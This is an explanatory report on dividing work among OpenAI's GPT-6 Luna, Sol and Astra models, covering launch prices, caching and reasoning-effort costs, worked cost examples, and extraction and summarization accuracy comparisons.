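# Dividing work among OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, Sol and Astra models

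## The three models, their prices and the proposed division of work

GPT-6 is a family of large language models, AI programs that take in text and write text in reply. OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, put the family on sale in September 2026 as three models named Luna, Sol and Astra, in ascending order of price and capability. All three can do many of the same tasks, such as summarizing a report, writing code or operating a website, so a customer with access to all of them has to decide which model gets each piece of work. This decision is called routing, whether a person or a program makes it.

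A short proposal that appeared on the day OpenAI completed the lineup assigns routine extraction and summarization to Luna, recurring coding and agent work to Sol, and the hardest jobs to Astra. Extraction means pulling specified items, such as the total and the due date, out of a document. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a browser or a code editor.

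The main argument for splitting work this way is that it saves money. Companies that build on the models send them work through an API, a software interface, and OpenAI bills that use by the token, quoting its prices per million tokens. Fortune (2026) explained that tokens are the units in which language models process data; in ordinary text, a token is a word or part of one. The input price applies to everything the customer sends, including instructions and attached documents, and the output price applies to what the model produces. OpenAI discounts cached input, which is text that the model has recently processed and the customer sends again. On the price list of late September, cached input cost a tenth of the normal input price on all three models.

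The bill also depends on reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model works through a problem before answering. Higher effort takes more time and more tokens. The scale runs from low to max, and according to *Using GPT-6*, OpenAI's guide for developers, GPT-6 Sol and Luna also accept "none", but Astra does not. Buyers therefore have more than three options, because they choose an effort level as well as a model.

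### How the names arose

OpenAI introduced the names Sol, Terra and Luna (Latin for sun, earth and moon) on 26 June 2026, when it previewed the previous generation, GPT-5.6. *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) explains that the number gives the generation and the names mark "durable capability tiers that can advance on their own cadence", so OpenAI can release a new Sol without a new Luna. Sol was then the flagship, Terra the balanced model for everyday work and Luna the fast, cheap one. At the US government's request, OpenAI at first gave access only to a small group of trusted partners. It released the models generally on 9 July. *Introducing GPT-5.6 series*, a notice on OpenAI's developer forum, recommended Sol for the hardest jobs, "frontier reasoning and long-horizon agentic work".

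That advice was out of date eight weeks later, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, using a new name for a new top tier. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era': OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*, reported for the technology site VentureBeat that the company presented the model as the likely beginning of artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI defines as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna followed on 22 September. OpenAI did not release a GPT-6 Terra, but it used the name again later in the autumn for GPT-6.1 Terra.

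Sol moved from first place to second but kept its name. OpenAI had promised that the tiers would last, but not that Sol would stay on top. GPT-6 Sol costs about what Terra used to. Its input price is $2 per million tokens, the same as GPT-5.6 Terra's after a cut in July, and its output price is $10, compared with Terra's $12. Anyone who wrote a rule in July to send hard problems to Sol should check whether it refers to the earlier Sol or to GPT-6 Sol.

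### Prices at launch

The table gives each model's price in US dollars per million tokens, and what the GPT-5.6 model of the same name cost just before the September launch.

| Model | Release | Input | Output | GPT-5.6 predecessor, input / output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 22 September 2026 | $0.10 | $0.50 | $0.20 / $1.20 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 22 September 2026 | $2.00 | $10.00 | $4.00 / $20.00 |
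| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | $10.00 | $50.00 | none |

Astra costs five times as much per token as Sol, and Sol costs twenty times as much as Luna, for both input and output. Moving a job to a cheaper model saves less than the difference in token price if that model needs more tokens or more attempts to finish it.

GPT-5.6 Luna started in June at $1 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens. OpenAI cut these prices by roughly 80% on 30 July, Axios reported in *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026). It then halved the input price with GPT-6 Luna, so in late September input tokens cost a tenth of what they had three months before.

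The 50% price cut OpenAI announced for GPT-6 Sol is measured against a
promotional price for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, according to *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Sol and Luna, Cutting API Prices by 50%* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol originally cost $5 for input and $30 for output. On 21 August OpenAI lowered those prices to $4 and $20 until at least 21 November, according to the Amazon Web Services notice *Amazon Bedrock announces reduced pricing for OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026). Compared with the original prices, GPT-6 Sol costs 60% less for input and two thirds less for output.

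OpenAI attributes the price cut to improvements in caching and in inference (running a finished model, as opposed to training it), according to Franzen's *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (2026). The caching claim has some support from the code-hosting company GitHub, which OpenAI cited as reporting that the changes had cut the share of prompt tokens needing fresh processing by more than half across billions of requests. Efficiency explains how OpenAI could lower its prices, but competition may have given it a reason to. In July, Axios described customers who cared increasingly about price and cheap Chinese models that put pressure on OpenAI and its rival Anthropic. GPT-6 Sol then launched at the same price as Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, $2 and $10, probably deliberately.

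An OpenAI spokesperson also told VentureBeat that the Sol and Luna rates are permanent, not promotional or introductory. This helps with budgeting, because the old Sol rate might have lapsed after a set date. The statement means only that the rates have no expiry date.

 OpenAI had, after all, changed Luna's price three weeks after its general release.

### Who assigned which work to which model

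The three-way division of work comes from VentureBeat's short description attached to Franzen's article of 22 September. The case for moving extraction and summarization to Luna rests on its low price, since the sentence on Luna opens with "At Luna's prices". Whether Luna does this work as well as Sol remains open. In the article itself, Franzen assigns Sol to building features, reviewing code, debugging and analyzing data, and Astra to projects that span several kinds of media and to harder problems in science and mathematics.

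OpenAI used different words the same day in its launch post, *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna*. So did *OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna now available* (2026), GitHub's notice to users of its coding assistant, Copilot. Ten days later OpenAI published fuller advice in *A model guide for the GPT-6 family* (2026), which the news site Newsroom America summarized in *OpenAI Publishes Model Guide for GPT-6 Family* (2026).

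| Source | Luna | Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Franzen, 22 September | Summaries, extraction, straightforward questions | Complex work that recurs, such as code review and data analysis | The most complex projects; harder science and mathematics |
| OpenAI, launch post, 22 September | Everyday work, at lower cost | Everyday work, at lower cost | The most demanding and important projects |
| GitHub, 22 September | Smaller, faster tasks | Interactive and agentic coding | No description |
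| OpenAI's guide, 2 October, per *OpenAI Publishes Model Guide for GPT-6 Family* | Focused tasks at scale; repeated work with a clear goal | Complex coding, research and computer use (GPT-6.1 Sol) | The hardest reasoning |

The clearest disagreement is over repeated work, for which VentureBeat recommends Sol, while OpenAI's guide recommends Luna if the goal is clear. A program that reviews every change to a company's code runs all day, so repetition alone can't settle which model it should use. *如何用好GPT-6系列AI模型？* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, lists the guide's examples of work for Luna: extracting the fields of an invoice, sorting requests into categories and producing structured summaries. In each case the customer knows beforehand what form the answer will take. That seems a better criterion than how often the work is repeated, and it would send most code review to Sol.

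VentureBeat's and OpenAI's wordings also differ on importance. OpenAI's launch post reserves Astra for projects that are "demanding and important", but a job can be important without being hard. Copying the right figure into a regulatory filing is easy, for example, but a mistake could be expensive. VentureBeat's formula would assign that job to Luna, while OpenAI's could at least justify using a better model, though OpenAI also earns more when customers consider their work important.

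GitHub writes for programmers, and the "smaller, faster tasks" it suggests for Luna are largely programming tasks. Luna therefore has a place in coding too, while Sol handles work that would "benefit from careful, multistep validation". Some of the press simplified this division. The News International's *OpenAI cuts API prices in half for GPT-6 Sol, Luna models* (2026) assigned coding to Sol and clerical work to Luna, leaving out the small coding jobs.

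OpenAI has also recommended different models for computer use, where a model operates websites and desktop programs much as a person would. It introduced Astra in *GPT-6 Astra* as "the world's best computer use model", but four weeks later its guide listed computer use under Sol. The guide refers to GPT-6.1 Sol, an upgrade released in the meantime, so it is poor evidence for what work should have gone to the GPT-6 Sol of 22 September.

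OpenAI has even changed which models it calls "everyday". It used the word for Terra in June, for both Sol and Luna in September, and for Sol alone when it launched GPT-6.2. None of these product descriptions gives a threshold for when a job is too hard for Luna. OpenAI's firmest advice is more general. It recommends matching the model to the workload rather than defaulting to the strongest, and measuring how often the task succeeds and how long it takes.

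That first piece of advice is fairly new. In its earlier guide to building with GPT-5.6, OpenAI acknowledged that the flagship at its highest reasoning setting had historically been the best option for long tasks. But it argued that Luna and Terra, given more computing time to reason, could often perform much like the older GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 for far less money. If that holds for GPT-6, a user whose task fails on Luna at low effort can either raise Luna's reasoning setting or move to Sol. The three-part formula includes only the move to Sol.

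### Where the models were available, and who does the choosing

Developers using the API choose a model by naming it in each request. The same program can send an invoice to Luna and the next request to Astra. Developers can also write a rule to automate the choice.

OpenAI first released Astra to a limited set of organizations and planned to open it over the following days to ChatGPT's Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise subscribers, the API and AWS. It released Sol and Luna on 22 September in the API and in two products: Codex, its coding agent, and ChatGPT Work, the part of ChatGPT for professional tasks. Gangwar (2026) reported in *ChatGPT's new GPT-6 Sol and Luna models are faster, better* that subscribers to the Plus, Pro, Business, Enterprise and Edu plans had access to both models there. People on the Free and Go plans got only Luna, in the desktop app, so they could not divide work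 between models.

Neither product is the ordinary ChatGPT chat, so the launch-day evidence suggests that people asking quick questions there were not choosing between Sol and Luna. Newsroom America's account of the launch mentions a gradual rollout "in ChatGPT" through the day, but that may refer only to the pace of release within ChatGPT Work.

Copilot users pick from a menu of models that depends on their plan. GitHub offered Luna on the Pro plan and above, but Sol only on the more expensive Pro+ plan and above. On the Business and Enterprise plans, administrators can switch GPT-6 models on or off for everyone in the company. GitHub bills both models by usage, so a wasteful choice raises the bill, as it does in the API. ChatGPT plans have usage limits, so a wasteful choice there uses up the subscriber's allowance sooner.

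## Working out what a job costs on each model

OpenAI charges by the token, but its customers want finished jobs, so the price list only becomes useful once someone has estimated how many tokens a job will take. The bill for one attempt is:

cost = (fresh input tokens × input price + cached input tokens × cached price + output tokens × output price) ÷ 1,000,000

The prices are per million tokens, hence the division, and fresh input is any input that isn't cached. Output includes the reasoning tokens the model generates as it works through the problem, which OpenAI bills as output although the API never shows them. *How are reasoning tokens, cached tokens, input tokens, and output tokens counted*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, gives the example of a model that uses 3,000 reasoning tokens to write a 300-token answer. OpenAI would bill this as about 3,300 output tokens, so an estimate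 based only on the length of the answer would be too low by a factor of about eleven.

At OpenAI's launch prices, a token costs 20 times as much on Sol as on Luna, and 100 times as much on Astra as on Luna. These ratios are the same for fresh input, cached input and output, so the mix of tokens in a job doesn't affect them. But the three models rarely use the same number of tokens, so the cost of a whole job usually differs by some other ratio.

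### A batch of documents

Suppose a company wants to extract a few facts from each of 100,000 documents. If each document and its instructions total 3,000 tokens and each answer is 300 tokens, the job uses 300 million input tokens and 30 million output tokens. This costs $45 on Luna ($30 for input and $15 for output), $900 on Sol and $4,500 on Astra.

These figures leave out reasoning. With 3,000 reasoning tokens per document, as in the forum example, the bills rise to $195, $3,900 and $19,500. Luna and Sol can run with reasoning switched off but Astra can't, so its bill will be higher than $4,500. It may be fairly close to that, since OpenAI's models use fewer reasoning tokens on simpler tasks.

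The gap between Luna and Sol is much harder to close than the gap between Sol and Astra. Luna could spend about 17,100 reasoning tokens on every document before it cost as much as Sol with reasoning off. Sol could spend only 3,600 before it reached Astra's floor. OpenAI gives the usual range as a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, depending on the problem. A Sol run at high effort could therefore plausibly cost more than an Astra run at low effort, while Luna will seldom end up costing more than Sol on this sort of job. (Whether Luna's extractions are accurate enough is another matter.)

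### An agent that makes 40 calls

On every call, the model behind an agent reprocesses the whole history of the job, including the instructions, its own earlier steps and whatever its tools returned. Franzen named this repeated context and the number of calls as growing factors in what agents cost.

An example agent makes 40 calls, each producing 500 output tokens, including reasoning. Its context starts at 10,000 tokens and grows by 2,000 per call, reaching 88,000 on the last. The inputs total 1.96 million tokens, of which only 88,000 are new. On GPT-6 Sol without caching, the input costs $3.92 and the output $0.20, for a total of $4.12.

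With caching, repeated input on GPT-6 Sol costs $0.20 per million tokens, a 90% discount. If the discount applies to everything except the 88,000 new tokens, the bill falls to $0.75. That figure is slightly too low, because OpenAI also charges for writing text to the cache. According to its guide to prompt caching, a cache write on GPT-5.6 and later models costs 1.25 times the normal input price, charged in place of that price. The new tokens then cost $2.50 per million on GPT-6 Sol, which brings the total to $0.79.

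The discount is also larger on some later models. Cached text on GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra costs a twentieth of the input price instead of a tenth. The table applies each model's actual rates, in US dollars per million tokens, to the same 40-call job.

| Model | Cached input | Cache write | Job without caching | Job with caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.01 | $0.125 | $0.21 | $0.04 |
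| GPT-6 Sol | $0.20 | $2.50 | $4.12 | $0.79 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.2 Sol | $0.10 | $2.50 | $4.12 | $0.61 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $1.00 | $12.50 | $20.60 | $3.97 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $0.40 | $10.00 | $16.48 | $2.43 |

GPT-6 Astra with caching costs slightly less than GPT-6 Sol without it. On long agent jobs, a company that has never checked its caching could therefore save about as much by fixing it as by switching from Astra to Sol.

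A job's cost can grow faster than its number of calls. If the same agent needs 80 calls instead of 40, the uncached bill on Sol rises to $14.64, more than three and a half times as much, because the extra calls have the longest histories. Caching lowers the 80-call bill to about $2.21 and reduces this effect, but doesn't remove it.

The figures with caching are close to a best case because they assume that about 96% of the input tokens come from the cache. OpenAI describes one deployment of a similar agent with a cache rate above 90%. At exactly 90%, the 40-call job on GPT-6 Sol would cost about $1.04.

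### When caching doesn't save money

The cache helps only if the beginning of a request, which OpenAI calls the prefix, exactly matches one that the model has recently processed. A timestamp at the top of the instructions, a change in the list of tools, or a summary that replaces the early part of a conversation is enough to break the match. Switching models in the middle of a job also loses the cache.

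Long pauses between calls can also raise the cost. OpenAI keeps text in the cache for at least 30 minutes, and each use restarts that period. If an agent stops before its 20th call to wait for someone's approval and the text expires, the model has to write about 46,000 tokens to the cache again. This adds roughly 11 cents to the Sol job, which is acceptable once but not at every step.

According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, customers have also been able to choose a 12-hour minimum since 20 October, with the write costing 2.5 times the input price. For text that a company uses every few hours, this pays for itself at the third use.

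Caching input that is never reused costs 25% more than processing it as ordinary input. This affects the batch of documents because, in the default mode, OpenAI ends the cached section after the latest message, so it caches each 3,000-token document even though no later request will use it. The surcharge raises the cost of the batch from $45 to $52.50 on Luna and from $4,500 to $5,250 on Astra. Developers can avoid it by switching to explicit mode, in which OpenAI caches only the sections they mark.

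The default mode can also fail to save money on text that does repeat. In *Gpt-5.6 prompt caching fails on partial prefixes*, a developer complained on OpenAI's forum that an application with a large fixed text followed by a short question got no cache hits. The developer paid full price for about 40,000 tokens per question, or 20 cents instead of 2 at GPT-5.6 Sol's original price. The developer had put the fixed text first, as OpenAI recommends, and went back to GPT-5.5 for that task. OpenAI's guide now describes this problem and its fix, which is to mark the end of the fixed text. Otherwise the model caches the text and the question as one piece, and the next question doesn't match. The problem is easy to miss because the application still works.

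These models also cache only text that is at least 1,024 tokens long. If ten requests share 300 tokens of instructions, it is therefore cheaper to lengthen the instructions to 1,024 tokens, say with worked examples, than to leave them short, but only if every later request reads them from the cache.

### Why the models use different numbers of tokens

A job's cost depends on how many tokens the model uses as well as on the 1:20:100 ratio of per-token prices for Luna, Sol and Astra. A stronger model may need less reasoning and make fewer false starts, and so use fewer tokens. At GPT-6 launch prices, Astra costs less than Sol if it uses less than a fifth as many tokens, and Sol costs less than Luna if it uses less than a twentieth as many.

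OpenAI says it trained Astra "to complete tasks in fewer tokens with fewer retries". In its developer guide, OpenAI reports that Astra did better than earlier models in several evaluations, with substantially fewer output tokens and at a lower estimated cost per task. Those earlier models did not include GPT-6 Sol, which came out after Astra and is harder to beat on cost than GPT-5.6 Sol was. Astra costs five times as much per token as GPT-6 Sol, but it cost 2.5 times as much as GPT-5.6 Sol at that model's promotional price.

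But Astra can also use more tokens than a job needs, all billed at Astra's prices. The same guide warns that it tends to write detailed, heavily formatted answers and may run broader tests than small coding tasks require. OpenAI suggests instructions to limit both, and a fair cost comparison should probably include those instructions.

An informal test from Astra's first days shows how much token counts can affect a cost comparison. In *The pelican comparison grid for Astra is pretty interesting*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) asked GPT-6 Astra and the three GPT-5.6 models to draw a pelican riding a bicycle in SVG, a format that describes an image in code. He ran the request at each effort level and recorded the token counts and prices. Astra's drawing at low effort cost 9.55 cents, and in his judgment it was better than any from GPT-5.6 Sol, even at Sol's highest settings.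 Astra also used significantly fewer tokens than GPT-5.6 Sol at every level, so the difference in total cost was smaller than the difference in token prices.

At $50 per million output tokens, 9.55 cents pays for about 1,900. The same money would buy about 9,500 from GPT-6 Sol, but the grid predates that model, so we can't use it to judge whether GPT-6 Sol could draw a comparable pelican with them. Willison also quoted GPT-5.6 Sol's original prices, not the promotional ones then in force. If the grid uses the original prices throughout, it overstates the cost of the GPT-5.6 Sol drawings by about half. This doesn't affect his main finding, because no GPT-5.6 Sol drawing matched Astra's at any price.

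The grid has only one drawing per cell, all judged by one person, on a task that few companies need done. Another run might well have produced a worse Astra pelican or a better Sol one. Still, the test shows that a model with a higher token price can sometimes give a better result for the same money. It also shows that more effort doesn't always help, since Willison preferred GPT-5.6 Sol's drawing at the xhigh setting to the one at max. A company could easily repeat his method with its own documents. Running ten invoices at every setting would cost very little and give the company more useful information than the pelican drawings.

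Willison also noticed that the same request came to 16 input tokens on Astra and GPT-5.6 Luna, but 26 on GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra. If the ten extra tokens are a fixed addition to every request, they hardly matter. If some models split text into more pieces than others, the difference would grow with the length of the document, and the $45, $900 and $4,500 above would need adjusting. One short prompt can't show which explanation is right, but counting the tokens in a long document on each model would.

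### Reasoning effort as a cost control

Changing the effort setting is the easiest way to change how many tokens a model uses. GPT-6 Sol and Luna run at medium effort by default, so a company that never changes the setting pays for medium reasoning even when sorting emails into folders. OpenAI recommends no reasoning for speed-sensitive jobs such as classification, low effort for drafting and customer support, medium for agentic coding and research, and high for hard reasoning and complex debugging. It advises using xhigh only when the customer's tests show a clear benefit that justifies the extra time and cost.

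GPT-6 models also have a pro mode, separate from the effort setting, in which the model does more work to produce one answer. OpenAI charges for all of that work at the ordinary token prices, so the price list doesn't show how much pro mode adds to the cost of a job, and the customer has to do a trial run to find out.

A developer can limit the cost of a call by capping its output tokens, but if the model reaches the cap while still reasoning, the developer pays for the input and the reasoning and gets no answer. OpenAI suggests that developers start by allowing at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output. Using all 25,000 would cost just over a cent on Luna, 25 cents on Sol and $1.25 on Astra, not counting input.

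During a long job, GPT-6 models that support this also let the developer raise effort for a difficult step and lower it again for routine ones without losing the cache, provided the developer adds each change as a new item at the end of the conversation. Editing the original setting can alter the hidden instructions at the start of the prompt and so lose the cached text. For the agent above, briefly raising effort on Sol is therefore fairly cheap to try before moving the job to Astra.

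Effort is also why nobody can fill in the formula exactly beforehand. OpenAI returns the number of fresh, cached and reasoning tokens with each response, so the practical way to estimate a large job is to run a small sample and multiply its cost.

### Speed, discounts and long prompts

The prices so far are for standard processing. OpenAI charges half as much for Batch, a service for work that doesn't need an immediate answer, and twice as much for Fast mode. Through Batch, the 100,000 documents cost $22.50 on Luna, $450 on Sol and $2,250 on Astra. A customer using Astra might have to submit them in parts, because all but the largest accounts have a queue limit of 200 million tokens or less.

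Fast mode began with GPT-5.6 Sol, for which OpenAI promised up to 2.5 times the standard speed. OpenAI's *Fast mode* says that cached text keeps its discount in this mode, so the 40-call job would cost about $1.59 on GPT-6 Sol. Some models also have an Ultrafast mode, which costs six times the standard price on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. On the GPT-6.2 models, it costs three times the standard price until the end of February 2027 and six times after that.

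If all of a company's work runs at the same speed, these multipliers don't change the price ratio between the models. They matter when some of the work can wait. Astra through Batch costs $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, not much more than GPT-6 Sol in Fast mode at $4 and $20. GPT-6.1 Sol in Ultrafast mode, at $12 and $60, costs more than GPT-6 Astra at standard speed. A company that chose Sol for a job to save money and then pays for Ultrafast should check whether it needs the speed.

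OpenAI has since added discounts on Luna, GPT-6.1 Terra and both GPT-6.2 models for work that can wait a few hours. An eligible background request costs 30% less if the customer accepts a two-hour window and 40% less if they accept an eight-hour one. Batch is still cheaper, at half price. OpenAI is phasing out Flex, which is also half price, and won't add it to new models.

At launch, OpenAI charged twice the usual rates for input and cached text, and 1.5 times the usual rate for output, on requests with more than 272,000 input tokens. The higher rates applied to the whole request, not only to the part above the threshold, so on Sol 272,000 fresh input tokens cost about 54 cents and 273,000 cost $1.09. The 40-call agent stays well below the threshold, but at the same rate of growth its 133rd call would cross it.

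It is unclear whether the surcharge still exists. OpenAI dropped the long-prompt columns from its price list in the autumn, but it had not announced the end of the surcharge in its changelog as of 5 November, and it still listed the surcharge on its GPT-6 Astra page in October. A customer with very long documents should either split them or check the bill for one such request before sending thousands.

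Some charges are the same whichever model does the work. OpenAI charges one cent for each web search, plus the token charges for the text it retrieves. If the agent searched the web on each of its 40 calls, and the retrieved text were part of the 2,000 tokens added each time, the searches would add $0.40 to every bill. The job would then cost about $0.44 on GPT-6 Luna, $1.19 on GPT-6 Sol and $4.37 on GPT-6 Astra, so Astra would be about ten times as expensive as Luna instead of a hundred times.

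## Sending extraction and summarization to Luna

On the batch of 100,000 documents, Luna costs $855 less than Sol. The saving is worthwhile only if Luna's extra mistakes cost less than $855 to find, fix or live with. Microsoft has published figures that allow a rough estimate for extraction. There is less evidence on summarization, and most of it concerns older models.

### What makes a job suitable for Luna

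OpenAI's examples of work for Luna, such as extracting the fields of an invoice, have a narrow goal and a fixed answer format. An invoice has one total, and the model only has to find it. Flagging anything unusual in the same invoice is much less suitable for Luna, because the model first has to decide what counts as unusual.

A fixed format also lets a program check part of the answer, such as whether the due date is a date, the line items add up to the total, or the category is on the list. Microsoft's *Use the Azure OpenAI Decisions API* (2026) describes a service that runs on GPT-6 Luna and returns this kind of answer. The service can determine whether a condition is true, pick one option from a fixed set, or score an input against a rubric. Microsoft suggests using it to classify content and route requests. The fixed set guarantees that Luna picks an allowed category, but not that the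 category is correct.

Volume matters because using Luna instead of Sol saves less than a cent per document. For 100 documents, the saving is 86 cents, which is less than the cost of the time someone would spend choosing a model. For a million documents, it is $8,550, enough to pay someone to write some quality checks and label some examples.

Not all extraction is routine, though. In Box's *How OpenAI’s GPT-5.4 improves data extraction across complex enterprise documents and industries*, the cloud storage company reported an overall accuracy of 78% for GPT-5.4, up from 72% for GPT-5.2. The billing software company Flexprice tested models on the billing terms in real signed contracts, and Flexprice's *Can your favorite model read the fine print?* (2026) reports that even the best model missed a fifth of them. (Flexprice also publishes an index that ranks GPT-6.1 Sol sixth and GPT-6 Luna twelfth,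 but the index mixes in public benchmarks and developer activity, so it isn't a measure of extraction accuracy.)

Very long documents are harder still. micro1 gave seven extraction systems, including GPT-5.5 at its maximum reasoning setting, 225 documents that averaged 358 pages and about 88,700 fields each. The systems differed mainly in whether they could finish. Even at five tokens per field, a complete answer would take more than 440,000 tokens. A company with documents like these should split them up before choosing a model.

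### Microsoft's test of document extraction

The best evidence on Luna's accuracy comes from Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud platform. Azure's Content Understanding service takes a document and a schema (a list of the fields to extract, with a description of each) and returns the values. Filcik (2026), a Microsoft product manager, published accuracy figures for the service running on several models in *Content Understanding adds GPT-6.1, 6, and 5.6*.

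Another language model scored the results by judging whether each extracted value matched the expected one. This is probably fairer than comparing the text character by character, which would mark "3 Sept 2026" as wrong if the expected value was "2026-09-03". But the judging model can also make mistakes, which matter more when two models' scores are close.

Given only the schema, Luna got 91.82% of fields right, GPT-6.1 Sol 95.74% and GPT-6 Astra 95.95%. Luna got almost twice as many fields wrong as Sol, while Astra did only slightly better than Sol. Microsoft then gave the models five labeled examples, which are documents with the correct answers filled in. This raised Luna's accuracy to 94.16% and removed more than a quarter of its errors.

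Astra's lead over Sol shrank from 0.21 to 0.11 percentage points with the examples. In a separate evaluation of extraction in the Preview version of the service, Sol scored 96.06% to Astra's 95.58% without examples and 97.10% to 97.06% with them. Microsoft's *Azure Content Understanding* (2026) recommends the generally available version for production work, so the first figures are more relevant to most customers. Still, since the models' order changed between versions, it's reasonable to treat them as equally accurate for this kind of work.

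The September division sends routine extraction to Luna, but Filcik recommends GPT-6.1 Sol as the default for extraction, with Luna where token cost matters most and a trial of Astra where errors have serious consequences. Microsoft earns more when a customer picks Sol over Luna, but it would have earned even more by making Astra the default, and its own accuracy figures support the advice.

A company may get quite different results on its own documents. In August, Microsoft tested earlier models on 71 types of document averaging 3.35 pages, according to its *Azure Content Understanding GPT-5 Series Guide* (2026). It averaged the scores over the fields and the document types. If the November test worked the same way, 91.82% is an average over clean forms and messy prose. A company whose invoices all have the same layout could expect higher scores from all three models, and the gap between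 Luna and Sol might well be smaller.

The August results also show how the trade-off between accuracy and cost has changed. GPT-5.4 Mini, the cheaper option then, was about 2% less accurate than GPT-5.2 and cost about half as much. Luna is about four points less accurate than Sol, but its tokens cost a twentieth as much.

### What it costs to avoid an error

The price per avoided error is the extra cost of a better model divided by the number of errors it avoids. The table shows this price for the batch of 100,000 documents, with one field per document, no labeled examples and Microsoft's accuracy figures. The last column compares each model with the one above it.

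| Model | Accuracy | Wrong fields | Batch bill | Cost per avoided error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 91.82% | 8,180 | $45 | |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 95.74% | 4,260 | $900 | $0.22 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 95.95% | 4,050 | $4,500 | $17.14 |

The $900 is the bill for GPT-6 Sol, so the table assumes that GPT-6.1 Sol, which Microsoft tested, costs the same. The rates for the 40-call agent fit this assumption, since they give both models the same bill without caching. The Microsoft test fits it too, since Astra's token bill was about five times Sol's, the same ratio as their token prices. This suggests that Astra used about as many tokens as Sol and that its efficiency on harder work didn't help here. Astra's real figure would be higher than $17, because the $4,500 leaves out Astra's reasoning, which can't be switched off.

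Whether a larger model is worth these prices depends on what an error costs the company. If an employee who costs $30 an hour needs two minutes to notice and correct a wrong field, each error costs $1. Sol is then worth the money at 22 cents per avoided error, and Astra isn't. If the fields are only tags in an archive that people rarely search, an error may cost less than a cent, and Luna is the better choice.

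Even when errors are very expensive, Astra is hard to justify on these figures, because a person can check Sol's results for less. If the same employee takes ten seconds to compare a field with the document, checking all 100,000 fields costs about $8,300. Sol's output contains 4,260 errors, so that is about $2 per error if the employee finds them all. People miss some errors, but they would have to miss almost nine in ten before Astra removed errors for less.

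Most documents have more than one field to extract, which strengthens the case for a better model. If the 300-token answer holds ten fields instead of one, the bills stay the same but Sol avoids ten times as many errors. The price per avoided error falls to about 2 cents for Sol and $1.71 for Astra. With 50 fields and a 1,500-token answer, the bills rise to $105 for Luna, $2,100 for Sol and $10,500 for Astra, but the price per avoided error falls to about 1 cent for Sol and 80 cents for Astra.

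Some companies care mainly about whether the whole document is right, for example because one wrong field holds up a payment. If errors were independent and equally likely in every field, about 43% of Luna's ten-field documents would be entirely correct, compared with 65% of Sol's and 66% of Astra's. In practice, errors probably cluster in difficult documents, which would leave more of the others without errors. But 92% accuracy per field can still mean that a large share of documents needs correcting.

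### OpenAI's factuality test

OpenAI measured how often the models make mistakes in an internal evaluation based on real conversations in which users had flagged an error. *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Sol and Luna, Cutting API Prices by 50%* reports that GPT-6 Sol made about half as many mistakes as GPT-5.6 Sol and came close to Astra's reliability. Luna at higher effort levels matched GPT-5.6 Sol at about a hundredth of the cost.

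Together, these two results imply that Luna makes about twice as many mistakes as GPT-6 Sol, even with the extra effort. Microsoft found almost the same ratio between Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol on a very different task. The similarity may be partly a coincidence, but twice the errors at a twentieth of the token price seems a fair first guess for someone who hasn't tested Luna yet.

Token prices alone don't explain the claim about cost. Luna's tokens cost a fortieth of what GPT-5.6 Sol's cost at the promotional price, so for the total cost to be a hundredth of GPT-5.6 Sol's, Luna would have to use only about 40% as many tokens, despite running at higher effort. At GPT-5.6 Sol's original prices, Luna could use 50% to 60% as many. Either is possible if GPT-5.6 Sol was itself running at a high setting, but a customer who used GPT-5.6 Sol at low effort shouldn't expect to save 99%.

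An internal test like this can show whether OpenAI's new models do better than its old ones on the mistakes that users complain about, but it is weaker evidence about anything else. Users flag only the errors they notice, so the test probably underrepresents plausible wrong answers, which are the most dangerous ones in extraction. If most of the flagged answers came from GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI selected questions that those models had already got wrong, which would make any successor look better. OpenAI, which was selling the models that did well, also chose the conversations and the scoring method.

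### Summaries are harder to check

An extracted total is either right or wrong, but a summary can include details the source doesn't support or omit something the reader needed. A reviewer has to compare each sentence with the source to find unsupported details, and has to read the whole source to find omissions, even though the summary was supposed to save that reading.

There is little evidence on small models, but it is favorable. Fronset's *Best Models for Content Summarization & Synthesis* (2026) compares models on turning structured content into summaries, with a judge grading each output from 0 to 10 against a rubric. GPT-5.4 Nano, one of OpenAI's smallest models, scored 9.29, and GPT-5.6 Luna scored 8.91. The much larger GPT-5.5 scored 6.83 and cost about seven times as much per run as Luna.

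This result isn't enough to conclude that small models write better summaries in general. A rubric for structured summaries may reward models that follow the format closely and penalize those that add explanations, which could explain GPT-5.5's low score. Fronset also has an interest in the result, because it advertises its benchmark as a way to find the cheapest model that is good enough. But the test is still relevant to Luna, since OpenAI recommends the model for structured summaries.

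FaithJudge measures how often models invent details, using a judging model that is shown examples of unsupported claims that people have marked. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) reports rates from about 6% to 21%, with smaller models mostly doing worse. Mistral Small, with 24 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), had a rate of 17.03%, compared with 11.94% for GPT-4.1. However, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had a rate of 6.26%, slightly better than the 6.65% of the more expensive Gemini 2.5 Pro. Qwen2.5-72B had the highest rate, though it has three times as many parameters as Mistral Small. A model's size or price is therefore a poor guide to how often it invents details.

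All of these models are at least a generation older than GPT-6 Luna, so the rates are out of date. The method also counts only unsupported claims, so a model that replaced a ten-page report with one vague but true sentence would get a perfect score.

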